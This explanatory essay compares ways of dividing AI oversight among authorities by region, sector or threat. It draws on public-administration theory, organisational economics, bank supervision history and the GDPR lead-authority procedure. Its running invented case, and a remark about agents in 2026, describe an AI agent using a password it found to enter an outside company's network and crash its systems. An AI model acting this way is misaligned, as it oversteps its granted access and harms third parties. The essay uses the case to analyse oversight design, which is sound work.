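# Dividing responsibility for overseeing AI systems by region, by function or by threat

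## What overseeing an AI system involves and how the work can be divided

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the public work of setting rules for AI systems, testing and monitoring them, investigating failures, enforcing the rules and responding to incidents. An authority is any public body that is responsible for part of this work, such as a regulator, ministry, testing institute or military command. A company may build an AI system in one country and run it in another, while its customers use it in hospitals, banks and police forces in many more. No existing authority covers all of these places and uses, so governments have to divide the work.

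The work of overseeing AI systems can be divided in three main ways. If it is divided by region, each authority is responsible for everything that happens in, or comes from, one territory. If it is divided by function, each authority is responsible for one sector of use, such as medicine or finance, or one kind of work, such as testing or enforcement, everywhere. If it is divided by threat, each authority is responsible for one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, wherever it appears. Real arrangements mix all three, and the choice between them arises within a single government, between a federation and its member states, and between countries.

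### The tasks of oversight

Rule-making happens before anything has gone wrong. An authority decides what a company must show before releasing a system and what customers may use the system for. For instance, a system that proposes drug doses might have to reach a specified accuracy on past cases. The work is slow, and legislatures usually stay involved.

Testing means running a system on chosen problems, and deliberately trying to make it misbehave, to learn what it can do and how it fails. Testers need scarce technical skills and access to the model itself, and their results hold only for the version they tested. Monitoring begins once people are using the system. It can find faults that testing missed, but it depends on logs and complaints, most of which private companies hold.

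An investigation reconstructs a single event, which can reasonably take a year. Investigators need the power to demand records before somebody deletes them. Enforcement imposes a consequence for what they find, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the system. The enforcing authority needs legal power over the company or something it owns. Response means stopping harm that is still going on by cutting off the system's access, warning other possible victims and getting services running again. It may come too late if it takes a day.

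Because the tasks require different resources, an authority that does one well may be unable to do another. For example, an institute with excellent testers may have no power to impose fines. The tasks also depend on each other, since investigators use the logs that monitoring produces and rule-makers should learn from what investigators find.

### From developer to user

Those who oversee an AI system seldom deal with just one company. The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system. Many developers now build general-purpose models, which other firms can use for many purposes and build into many products. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. Often another company, between the developer and the deployer, runs the model on its own servers.

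The parties along this chain know and control different things. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, but may not know that a customer has connected the model to a purchasing system. The deployer knows about the connection but cannot inspect the training. The user sees only what appears on the screen. A developer that sells access can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once, while a deployer can only switch off its own copy or account. A developer cannot withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

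### One intrusion, four countries

An invented case shows how this affects responsibility. A company in country A trains a general-purpose model. A cloud firm runs the model on servers in country B. A hospital in country C uses it to order medicines as an agent, a system that takes actions in other software by itself. When a delivery is late, a pharmacist tells the agent to find it. The agent finds a password in an old email, logs in to a freight company's network in country D and, while searching for the parcel, brings down the company's dispatch system. Nobody at the hospital intended this. Real cases are more complicated, but AI agents did break into outside networks in 2026.

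Dividing oversight by region produces four answers. A's authority oversees what comes from A, including the model, while B's oversees the servers, C's the hospital, and D's the damaged network. The countries would need another rule to choose among them, such as one based on origin, which would make A responsible, or one based on effect, which would make D responsible. Regulators often speak of a home authority, in the country where a company is based, and a host authority, in the country where people use its system. For the developer, these are in A and C. (Host here does not refer to hosting the model on servers, which happens in B.) D is neither home nor host, and everyone who could stop the agent, except the freight company itself, is outside D.

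Governments can divide oversight by function in two ways, by sector of use or by kind of work, and the results differ. If each authority covers a sector, a health authority handles the hospital and a transport authority handles the freight company. The model belongs to no sector, so the developer may answer to neither. If each authority does one kind of work, none is responsible for the whole incident. A testing authority has to explain why no test caught the agent using passwords it had found, an investigating authority traces the login, and an enforcement authority decides on penalties.

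Under division by threat, an authority for cyberattacks handles the whole case in all four countries. This is the neatest answer, but it relies on somebody recognising the threat. For the first few hours, the freight company sees only that its dispatch system has crashed, which could be an ordinary fault. If the agent had also cancelled an insulin order, patients would be in danger, and the cyber authority would have to pass that part of the case to someone else.

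That handover is an example of a seam, a boundary between two authorities that information or a decision must cross. A gap is something no authority is responsible for, such as the developer when every authority oversees a sector. An overlap is something more than one authority is responsible for, as when A and D both open an investigation. In an overlap, governments may name a lead authority to make the decision or speak for the others.

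### Gulick's four bases of organisation

Scholars of public administration debated the same choice long before AI systems existed. Luther Gulick, an American scholar and adviser on government reform, held in "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937) that an organisation can group its workers by purpose, by process, by the persons or things they deal with, or by place. The political scientist Herbert Simon attacked this scheme in "The Proverbs of Administration" (1946). His examples from city and county government, in the middle column below, are still a convenient way to explain the scheme.

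| Gulick's basis | Example from local government | Nearest counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A health department | Division by threat: an authority that exists to prevent one kind of harm |
| Process | An engineering bureau | Division by function: an authority for one kind of work, such as testing |
| Persons or things | A health unit for schoolchildren | Division by function: an authority for one sector, such as hospitals |
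| Place | Fire companies around the city | Division by region |

Division by function therefore covers two of Gulick's bases, and a sector regulator and a testing institute have little in common besides the label. The match with Gulick's bases is loose elsewhere too. A medical regulator could be classified by its purpose, safe treatment, just as well as by its clientele.

Simon explained this looseness by arguing that purposes form a chain. A typist strikes the keys to get a letter typed, and the office wants the letter typed so that it can reply to an inquiry. Each step is the purpose of the step before it and a process for achieving the next. In the same way, testing models is a means of finding dangerous ones, which is a means of preventing attacks. Simon also argued that place and clientele are part of the purpose, since a fire department exists to reduce losses in a particular city.

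Nobody can therefore classify an authority without knowing what larger body it belongs to. Simon's example was a unit that provides health services to schoolchildren in one Oregon county. It counts as a unit for an area if it belongs to a body that provides the same service across the state, and as a unit for a clientele if it belongs to one that serves children of all ages. If it belongs to an education department, it is a unit for a purpose or a process, and Simon thought it impossible to say which.

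A team that checks medical AI systems in country C for weaknesses to cyberattack could be a division by region, function or threat, depending on its parent organization. If the parent is an international body that does the same check in every country, the division is by region. If it is C's cyber agency, which covers all sectors, the division is by function. If it is C's medical regulator, which has other teams for other dangers, the division is by threat. The staff may do identical work in all three cases, but their colleagues and the other bodies they have to ask for help will differ.

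This is also why real arrangements are mixed. Simon described cities that organise their main departments by purpose, then place an engineering bureau inside the public works department and spread fire companies across districts. An organisation can use every basis somewhere, but at each point of division it has to choose one and give up the advantages of the others.

### Simon's objection, and the replies

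Simon objected that principles of this sort are like proverbs, which come in contradictory pairs. For example, the principle that specialisation raises efficiency doesn't help a city decide how to divide its nurses' work. The city can specialise them by district, so that each does all the nursing in one area, or by function, so that some examine schoolchildren and others treat tuberculosis.

I think his better example is a pair of imaginary reports on the health of schoolchildren. One finds that the health department has no control over health work in schools and that coordination is poor, and it recommends that the school board hand the work over to the department. The other finds that the school board has little control over children's health and that coordination is poor, and it recommends the opposite transfer. Each report is sensible on its own, but each transfer would create a new division,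 either between schoolchildren's health and the rest of their schooling or between their health and the rest of public health.

Simon was scathing about the arguments that officials used to settle such cases. A British committee of 1918 had rejected organisation by clientele, arguing that it leads to "Lilliputian administration", with each department too small to provide a good service. He replied that the committee offered no proof that a child health unit would work worse in a department of child welfare than in a department of health. He also found no data behind the more careful comparisons by Gulick and others. He wanted researchers to treat the principles as criteria, apply all of them to each case, and find out how much weight each criterion deserves.

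Gulick's defenders say that Simon criticised a position Gulick did not hold. Thomas Hammond, a political scientist who wrote the first detailed defence in 1990, found little real disagreement between the two men over the four bases. Sharp and Housel (2004), in *Ghosts in the Bureaucratic Machine*, quote Hammond's view that the principles are "rules of thumb", useful for thinking about trade-offs when no exact method exists. They also quote Gulick's warning that a principle which suits an organisation at one stage may not suit it at the next.

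Ion Georgiou replied more harshly to Simon in *A Blast at the Past* (2013). He points out that Simon asks whether any increase in specialisation raises efficiency, but then compares two kinds of specialisation, neither of which is more specialised than the other. That is correct, but Simon's problem remains, because the city still has to assign its nurses one way or the other. Georgiou's stronger evidence is Gulick's text. Gulick wrote that "there is apparently no one most effective system of departmentalism", and by Georgiou's count he listed 14 advantages and 16 disadvantages across the four bases. Georgiou concludes that Gulick was offering a guide to combining the bases in a particular context and never meant to pick one as the best.

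Georgiou has the stronger case about what Gulick claimed, but Simon's objection that the scheme does not help anyone choose still seems to hold. A planner with thirty considerations still does not know how much weight to give each one. Georgiou fairly notes that Simon could not say either, since he proposed overall efficiency as the criterion but gave no workable way to measure it. Georgiou also leaves the positive case for Gulick's theory to others, and he grants that Gulick's school of thought rose to prominence on arguments as fragile as Simon's. Breese (2013), in *Conceptualising the nature of work*, considers Gulick's contribution important but flawed and some of Simon's criticisms legitimate.

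There is little evidence from practice. Sharp and Housel describe one case, Oklahoma's state health department, where the FBI arrested a deputy commissioner in 2000 for soliciting a bribe from a nursing home operator. It later emerged that some employees on the payroll had no identifiable job. Sharp and Housel argue that the department decayed because its managers ignored basic principles of administration. They may be right, but the case does not compare different ways of dividing the work.

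### Who decides when authorities disagree

A second part of the dispute over Gulick bears on lead authorities. Gulick's principle of unity of command held that a worker should take orders from only one superior. Simon answered that no organisation has ever worked like this, because "authority is zoned". For example, a line officer follows the accounting department on how to requisition supplies and his own chief on other things. Georgiou objects that Gulick was concerned with the people who receive orders, and that Simon changed the subject to how their superiors reach decisions.

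In the invented case, a cyber authority might order the hospital to disconnect its agent at once while a health authority orders it to keep medicines moving. The hospital cannot obey both. Simon thought unity of command was easier to defend in a narrower form, in which a subordinate who receives conflicting orders knows whose to follow. A lead authority provides roughly this. Simon also saw a drawback. When a city's training officer and its police chief disagree about police training and the chief prevails, the decision gives more weight to knowledge of policing than to knowledge of training. Similarly, naming the cyber authority as lead would settle the hospital's problem but give less weight to what the health authority knows about patients.

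Naming a lead authority is harder at some levels than at others. Simon observed that in a large organisation with many layers, two members who need to deal with each other must send the matter up to a common superior and wait for the answer to come back down. Inside one government there is a common superior, usually a minister or a cabinet. In a federation, the constitution and the courts decide when federal law displaces state law (pre-emption). A, B, C and D have no common superior, so they can have a lead authority only as long as all four agree to have one.

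### Three tests

No single principle determines which division is best, so we need criteria that apply to all three. Coordination effort is the work authorities must do to pass information and decisions between them before anyone can act. If D's authority leads on the intrusion, it needs test results from A, server logs from B and the pharmacist's account from C, and each request goes to a body with its own law on what it may share. Accountability is clear if an outsider could say in advance which authority must answer for a failure. The freight company in D, which had never heard of the hospital, probably could not have done so under any of the regional rules. Speed of response is the time from the first sign of harm to a measure that stops it.

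These can conflict, which makes them hard to add up into something like Simon's overall efficiency. A single cyber authority with powers in all four countries might cut off the agent within the hour, but if it cut off the wrong hospital, it would be unclear which of the four parliaments could hold it to account.

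## How the choice of division changes the cost of coordination

How much effort coordination takes depends on which pieces of work an organisation puts under the same manager. Economists have studied this mostly in companies, but *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2006) presents a model simple enough to apply to public authorities. An M-form (multi-divisional) organisation groups its work by product or region so that each unit is self-contained, as General Motors did in the 1930s with its Chevrolet and Oldsmobile divisions. A U-form (unitary) organisation groups its work by speciality, as Ford did in the 1920s with separate manufacturing and sales departments. The model leaves out rivalry and laziness, so the only difficulty is that managers know different things.

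### Four tasks and three managers

The smallest version has two specialities and two regions, which makes four tasks. For AI oversight, the specialities could be testing and enforcement, and the regions North and South. Two middle managers look after two tasks each. A top manager chooses which plans the organisation tries, such as a new rule that companies must keep logs of what their AI agents do.

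Tasks in the same region have to fit each other in their details. Suppose testers in North find a fault in version 5 of a model. An enforcement order has to name version 5, describe the fault in terms the testers can check, and take effect once the developer has a repaired version ready. If any of these details is wrong, the order is worthless. Qian and colleagues call this kind of fit attribute matching, and give the example of a truck, which won't run if its engine and body don't fit together. No plan settles every detail in advance, so managers have to redo the matching whenever something unexpected happens.

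Tasks in the same speciality benefit from being alike but don't have to be, a relationship called attribute compatibility. If North and South use the same test, a developer can run it once and the testers can share equipment. Using different tests costs everybody more, but the orders in both regions still work.

Under division by region, North's manager handles both testing and enforcement there and matches them without error. Only the top manager can make North's tests compatible with South's, and he doesn't know enough to do it fully. Under division by function, the testing manager sees the tests in both regions and keeps them compatible. The top manager then has to match testing with enforcement, and he learns the details from messages that are each correct with probability λ. Messages are sometimes wrong partly because specialists use different terms. For example, a tester reports how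 often a model misbehaves, while a lawyer needs to know whether the company broke a rule.

### The payoffs

The organisation starts with a payoff of R per period. A plan is good with probability p. If it is good and the managers match the attributes correctly, it adds R in that period and every later one. If it fails, it costs R for one period, after which they can try another plan. Payoffs one period later count for δ times as much, where δ is less than 1. Learning to match attributes costs C if two managers do it and C/2 if one does. Finally, s is the share of the first period's gain that survives when the regions' work is not fully compatible. If the organisation tries each plan everywhere at once, its expected total payoff is:

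- By region: [−C + pR(1 + s + δ/(1 − δ))] / (1 − δ)
- By speciality: [−C/2 + pλ²R(2 + δ/(1 − δ))] / (1 − δ)

The λ is squared because the messages from both specialities have to be right. An organisation that never tries anything gets R/(1 − δ).

In an invented example where R and C are 1, δ is 0.9 and p is 0.5, doing nothing is worth 10. Division by region is worth 45 if compatibility is perfect (s = 1), and division by speciality is worth 50 if every message is correct. The value of division by speciality falls to about 39.6 if one message in ten is wrong, and it equals the 45 for division by region when about 95 per cent of messages are correct. Halving s lowers the value of division by region only to 42.5.

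The claim that bad messages do more harm than incompatibility is largely an assumption of the model. It suits trucks but may not always suit oversight. If South's rules are laxer than North's, developers might move to South, which would be worse than some wasted testing.

The same reasoning extends to m specialities and n regions. Ignoring compatibility, division by region does better when

pR(2 + δ/(1 − δ))(1 − λᵐ) > C(1 − 1/n).

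The left side is the expected loss from incorrect messages. The right side is the gain from specialisation, which is the saving when one manager learns to match attributes for all regions instead of n managers each learning to do so. More specialities favour division by region, because more messages have to be right. If each message is correct 95 per cent of the time, two are both correct 90 per cent of the time, but ten are all correct only 60 per cent of the time. More regions favour division by speciality.

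Few people can test the most capable AI models, so setting up a testing institute in every region would probably be expensive, which is a good reason for regions to share one. Sharing saves less if the work differs between sectors, because a central body would have to learn each sector separately. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues against a single central regulator on the grounds that assessment and certification in healthcare would differ from those in telecommunications.

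*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the bodies with enforcement powers are generally not those with AI mandates. Enforcement therefore usually depends on one specialist body explaining a technical problem to another.

The model does not treat division by threat separately. A unit is M-form if it holds all the pieces that must fit together, and dividing by region is only one way to achieve that. A cyber authority with its own testers, investigators and lawyers is M-form, and so is a medical regulator with the same kinds of staff. A testing institute that serves every regulator is U-form, so division by function can produce either form.

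Qian and colleagues' assumption that a regional manager sees everything needed for matching is often untrue of AI, because knowledge is scattered between developer, deployer and user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "many-hands problem". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a failure for which the user is legally responsible might be the fault of another company in the supply chain. Regulators then have to coordinate, which is especially hard across borders. In such cases a regional authority, too, relies on messages and loses much of its advantage.

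### Trying a rule in one region first

Division by region also lets the organisation try a plan in North and extend it to South only if it works. South gets the benefits later if the plan is good, but avoids both the disruption and the cost of learning the plan if it is bad. With perfect compatibility, a small trial is better than a full one when p is below (R + C)/(2R + δC), or about 0.69 with the numbers above.

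Small trials can make division by region the better choice even if every message is correct. With the same numbers, division by region is better than division by speciality when p is between about 0.10 and 0.34. At p = 0.12, a trial in one region is worth more than doing nothing, but introducing the plan everywhere is worth less than doing nothing under either form.

An organisation divided by speciality could let its testers adopt the new log rule in both regions before its enforcement staff do. The top manager would then have to match the new tests to the old enforcement procedures, and later to the new ones. Qian and colleagues show that this is always worse than changing everything at once. The organisation could instead change both testing and enforcement in North alone. They find that this can be better than a full trial when p and λ are low, although it doesn't save on learning costs.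 They consider it less realistic because it would split shared equipment and overload the top manager. It seems realistic enough for regulators, though, since a national authority can limit a trial rule to one city or a few volunteer companies. The flexibility gained by dividing by region is therefore probably a smaller advantage in oversight than in the model.

The evidence for these predictions is historical. US carmakers and chemical companies, which were attempting bold new products, mostly adopted the M-form, while five of the eight large steelmakers kept the U-form. Qian and colleagues also cite Soviet and Chinese central planning. The cases fit the model, but they infer the probability of success from the character of each industry rather than measuring it.

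Many proposed rules for AI have little track record, so p is likely to be low and small trials look attractive. But a trial is informative only if a rule's faults appear during it. A year without a disaster in North is weak evidence that a rule works if the disaster it is meant to prevent might happen once in thirty years.

Trials also don't help an authority that suddenly has too much work. *Attribute Coordination in Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2001) considers shocks to the capacity of units as well as to attributes. When both occur, centralisation does better if communication is good. A wave of incidents in South might be a shock to capacity if somebody has to decide quickly whether to send testers from North.

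### Whose orders prevail

Several people may also want to use the same thing in incompatible ways. Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, call such a thing an asset. In oversight, an asset might be the power to disconnect a hospital's AI agent. In their model, specialists think about how to use a single asset, and coordinators think about how to use several together. Each asset has a chain of command, and the most senior person with an idea for the asset decides how to use it. A coordinator's idea has value only if she controls all the assets it needs, so a specialist who controls one of them can block her.

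Suppose two assets each have one specialist, and a coordinator works on both. Each specialist has an idea worth v with probability q, and the coordinator's idea is worth w. The coordinator should be senior to the specialists if (2 − q)w > 2v. If specialists rarely have ideas, the coordinator's idea only needs to be worth slightly more than one of theirs. If they nearly always have ideas, it must be worth almost as much as two. Hart and Moore add that people with broad tasks, such as the coordinator, probably have ideas less often than specialists. If so, the best arrangement always makes coordinators senior, because an idea that is both rare and worth little would not justify giving anyone the task of coordinating.

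This supports giving the lead in an incident to an authority that sees several sectors. A plan to disconnect a faulty model from hospitals and freight companies at the same time fails if the transport regulator keeps its sector connected. Hart and Moore give an army in battle as an example of a situation that suits such a hierarchy. The officers have no time to confer, so soldiers obey the most senior one who has given an order. Authorities responding to a fast incident are in a similar position, but they have months to bargain when making rules.

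Hart and Moore also find that two people should not each be senior to the other on a different asset. If a health authority has the final say over hospitals and a cyber authority over servers, each can block the other's plans that need both hospitals and servers. When each idea concerns just one asset, though, it can be best for each authority to lead on its own subject, as heads of department often do.

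They conclude that, in general, large gains from coordination favour a centralised organisation and small gains favour separate organisations. Moderate gains can favour a single decentralised organisation, in which specialists make more of the decisions. They leave the comparison of M-form and U-form to future research.

### Authorities that favour their own side

Authorities may also have reasons to mislead each other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model two divisions whose managers each know only their own local conditions. Division 1 loses

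(d₁ − θ₁)² + k(d₁ − d₂)²,

where θ₁ stands for its local conditions, d₁ and d₂ for the two divisions' decisions, and k for the importance of coordination. Each manager gives his own division's results a weight of b and the other's a weight of 1 − b, with b running from 1/2 (impartial) to 1 (wholly selfish). Under centralisation, both report to an impartial headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they report to each other and decide for themselves. Nobody can verify a report.

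Suppose North and South are setting deadlines for repairing a model. North wants a long deadline because its hospitals depend on the model, and South wants a short one. A headquarters would choose deadlines closer together than either wants, so both exaggerate their needs. The more a common deadline matters, the more headquarters compromises and the more the two regions exaggerate. If they talk directly instead, they exaggerate less when a common deadline matters more, because each becomes more willing to adjust to the other.

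If b is 0.8 and k is 1, the formulas imply that a manager would like headquarters to believe his conditions are 33 per cent further from average than they are, and the other manager to believe they are 93 per cent further. When k rises to 4, the figures are 50 and 69 per cent, so headquarters still gets more accurate reports than the other manager does, but by a smaller margin.

As a result, decentralisation can be better even when coordination is very important. It is better for any finite k if b is at most 17/28, which means that managers weigh their own side's results at most about one and a half times as heavily as the other's. It is also better at any b if k is small enough. Centralisation is better when coordination matters a lot and the managers are strongly biased.

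The companies that Alonso and colleagues describe tried to reduce managers' bias toward their own divisions. General Motors once paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits. It later also tied bonuses to the whole corporation's results, which its president Alfred Sloan thought mattered almost as much as the committees he had set up for coordination. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) gives an example from government, the dispute over creating a US director of national intelligence, in which critics defended some competition and independence between agencies.

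A national AI regulator answers to its own parliament and usually has little reason to care about another country's hospitals. Its bias, b, is therefore likely to be high, which favours a common decision-maker, but countries have no impartial headquarters to take that role. A lead authority chosen from among them is a poor substitute. Alonso and colleagues consider a version of their model in which one manager decides first and the other follows. The leader fits his decision more closely to his own conditions because he knows the follower will have to adjust. If coordination is important enough, an impartial headquarters does better than this arrangement at any level of bias.

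### Counting the links

A rough count with illustrative numbers can show how the choice of boundary affects the number of handovers. Suppose there are three regions, three sectors (medicine, finance and transport) and three threats (cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud). Every authority that an event touches needs a link with each of the others, so two authorities need one link, three need three, and n need n(n − 1)/2.

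In event X, a flaw in a popular model lets attackers into companies in every region and sector. In Y, a swindler uses an AI system to deceive one bank's customers. In Z, a fraud against banks in two regions begins with a break-in. In W, a gang in one region uses a model to break into a hospital and a bank, commit fraud and look for instructions for making a toxin.

| Event | Regions, sectors and threats touched | Links if divided by region, function or threat | Share in first mix | Share in second mix |
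|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Y | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 40% |
| Z | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 20% | 20% |
| W | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 10% | 30% |

In the first mix, division by region needs an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 links per event. Division by function (here, by sector) needs 0.7, and division by threat needs 0.5. In the second mix, the figures are 0.5 by region, 0.6 by function and 1.1 by threat, which reverses the ranking.

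The rule is to divide responsibility along the boundary that events cross least often, after allowing for specialist skill and the harm caused by delay. To compare divisions, a planner would multiply each type of event's share of all events by the number of links it requires between authorities and by the cost of each link, including the harm done while the authorities confer. The planner would then add up the results for each division, along with the cost of any specialists that several authorities have to employ separately.

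### How easily the ranking changes

Nobody knows the shares in advance, and small changes in them can change which division leads. If the first mix turns gradually into the second, division by threat leads until W reaches about 16 per cent of events, division by function leads from there to 20 per cent, and division by region leads above that. Attackers could cause such a shift by seeking out places where authorities coordinate badly. Governments need incident reports to estimate the shares, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting and a consequence for failing to report.

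Links also differ in cost. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes between occasional meetings of agencies, standing committees, and permanent arrangements with their own resources and protocols for sharing information. Permanent arrangements take a lot of work to set up but little to use in an emergency. Authorities that deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons may hold secrets that they cannot easily share. If links between them cost more than 1.4 times as much as links between sector regulators, division by function costs less than division by threat in the first mix.

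A lead authority reduces the number of links because the other authorities need to deal only with the leader. The European Union has 27 member states, and 27 authorities would form 351 pairs but need only 26 links to a leader. With three each of regions, sectors and threats, a leader narrows the differences between the three ways of dividing responsibility but leaves both rankings unchanged.

Delay can matter more than how often an event occurs. In the second mix, X makes up only 10 per cent of events, but it spreads through every region and sector while the authorities confer. If the cost per link is more than three times as high in X as in the other events, division by threat again has the lowest coordination cost.

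The count leaves out coordination inside an authority, but a cyber authority covering three regions would have regional offices that also have to pass information to each other. The count also assumes, like the model of Qian and colleagues, that the authorities have the same aim. If North's authority wants to protect a local developer, it may withhold the test results that South needs, no matter how good the link between them is.

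## Dividing by region between countries

No authority stands above countries, so each government decides for itself which AI systems it has a right to oversee. Governments usually claim that right because the company behind the system is established in their territory (the home authority's claim), because the company offers the system to people there (the host authority's claim), or because the system caused harm there.

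*Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), relies on the first two grounds. It covers companies established in the EU and foreign companies that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people there. The EU's AI Act also covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce. American courts have used the third ground, harm, against foreign cartels since the 1940s.

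Each ground causes problems if every country relies on it. In the invented case, where a hospital's AI agent in country C broke into a freight company's network in D, a rule based on where the developer is established would leave the developer to its home authority in A. The freight company would depend on that authority choosing to act, and developers could move to whichever country was least strict. A rule based on where the harm occurs would give dozens of authorities the same case whenever a popular model had a flaw. Gaps appear when countries choose different grounds. If A's law covers only harm inside A, and D's law covers only companies established in D, neither country is responsible for overseeing a developer in A whose model damages a network in D.

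A claim also has little effect unless the authority can enforce it. The developer can ignore a fine from D if it has no staff, assets or customers there.

### How bank supervisors divided home from host

Bank supervisors have struggled to divide responsibility between countries since the 1970s. In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid Herstatt German marks but never received the dollars it owed them in New York, where it was still morning. The central banks of the leading industrial countries responded by creating the Basel Committee, which in 1975 agreed on a short set of principles known as the Concordat.

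The Concordat, which had no legal force, made home and host authorities jointly responsible for a bank's foreign offices, so that no office would escape supervision. The host authority was mainly responsible for liquidity, meaning whether an office had the cash to pay its debts as they fell due. For solvency, meaning whether an office's assets were worth more than its debts, the home authority was responsible for branches, because they are part of the parent bank, and the host was mainly responsible for subsidiaries, because they are separate companies.

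The collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 exposed a gap. Its Luxembourg subsidiary was a holding company, which Luxembourg did not supervise as a bank, and the Italian authorities refused to stand behind the subsidiary's debts. The committee revised the Concordat in 1983 and adopted consolidated supervision, under which the home authority examines a banking group's worldwide business as a whole. It also advised host authorities to discourage or forbid the operations of banks whose home supervision they thought inadequate.

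Dividing oversight by country achieved little when a bank had no real home country, as the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed. Agha Hasan Abedi founded it in 1972 with a holding company in Luxembourg. The holding company had two main banks under it, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while the managers ran the group from London. BCCI eventually operated in about 70 countries.

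Formally, Luxembourg was responsible for the solvency of the British branches, because they belonged to the Luxembourg bank. But nearly all of the group's business was outside Luxembourg, whose small supervisory authority had little chance of checking it and no clear legal power over the holding company. The Bank of England saw the London operation but treated Luxembourg as the home authority. The Cayman authorities were responsible for the other bank. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors. Because nobody examined both sets of books together, BCCI could hide bad loans and trading losses by moving them between the banks.

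In the late 1980s supervisors from several of these countries formed a college, a group that meets to discuss one bank. It helped them exchange information but did not make any of them responsible for the bank as a whole. In 1991 the Bank of England commissioned a report from the auditors Price Waterhouse, which found fraud on a huge scale. Supervisors in several countries coordinated well to close the bank on 5 July that year, but by then BCCI had been open for nineteen years.

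The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Every international bank was to have a home authority capable of consolidated supervision and entitled to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A bank that wanted to open an office abroad needed the consent of both the home and host authorities. If the host authority found that a bank did not meet these standards, it could restrict the bank or keep it out. A European directive of 1995 also required a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's arrangement.

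Colleges became common after the financial crisis of 2008, but the crisis also showed that a legitimate home authority can be too weak for its task. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had collected savings in Britain through a branch, with Iceland as the home authority. When the bank failed, Iceland could not promptly repay the British savers. Britain froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law and paid the savers itself.

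Two of the remedies are hard to copy for AI. A host country can keep a bank out by refusing it a licence, but people can use most AI systems over the internet without any authority having approved them. Consolidated supervision relies on group accounts, and AI developers produce no comparable record of a model's combined risks across all its deployers.

### The lead-authority rule in EU data protection

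The GDPR goes further than the Concordat because it gives one national authority the lead by law and provides a way to overrule it. This applies to cross-border processing, which roughly means that a company uses personal data through establishments in several member states, or through one establishment but with substantial effects on people in several. The procedure, called the one-stop shop, has five steps.

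1. Under Article 56, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. If a complaint concerns only one other country, that country's authority must tell the lead, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case.
2. Under Article 60, the lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. As the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2020* (2020) explain, they then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit.) If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
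3. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again.
4. If it does not, Article 65 requires the Board to settle the dispute, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2021* (2021) confirm that the result is binding. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to reach a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
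5. The lead has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

The GDPR's deadlines for a dispute (four weeks, two months, two weeks and one month) add up to a tolerable total of about four and a half months, or slightly more if the lead authority revises its draft. The longer delays can arise before the dispute, because the GDPR requires the lead authority to submit a draft "without delay" but sets no date.

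Some cases have taken years as a result. The Irish Data Protection Commission leads on most large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million in an inquiry that began in September 2021. A complaint about Meta took even longer. The privacy group noyb filed it on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The Board later told Ireland to widen its investigation, and Ireland argued before the General Court in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* that the Board had no power to give such an instruction. Ireland lost in January 2025, more than six and a half years after noyb filed the complaint.

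The EDPB counted 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures begun across the EU in 2025, and 572 of them led to final decisions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints that year, up from 145 the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It received 16,160 new cases of all kinds and concluded 11,734, so its backlog grew by about 4,400.

Critics say Ireland is reluctant to act against companies it wants to keep. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Spain and Italy have formally expressed concern about Ireland's record. It also quotes noyb's figure that Ireland has collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it has announced against major companies. In 2025, Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta executive, as its third commissioner.

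Ireland defends its record by pointing to the €4.04 billion in fines its Data Protection Commission has imposed since 2018. In 2025 the commission also achieved 163 amicable resolutions through the Article 60 procedure and received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators. On AI, it stresses that it works closely with those regulators on model training, and argues that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist".

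The uncollected fines are weaker evidence against Ireland than they seem, because companies generally do not pay while an appeal is pending and the regulator does not control the courts. The disputes over draft decisions are stronger evidence. In 2021 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, other authorities objected, and the fine after the Board's decision was €225 million. This does not prove favouritism, but it fits Alonso and colleagues' result that a leader chosen from among the parties gives its own conditions too much weight. The case also shows that the Board can correct a bad draft, though it can do much less when a regulator never submits one.

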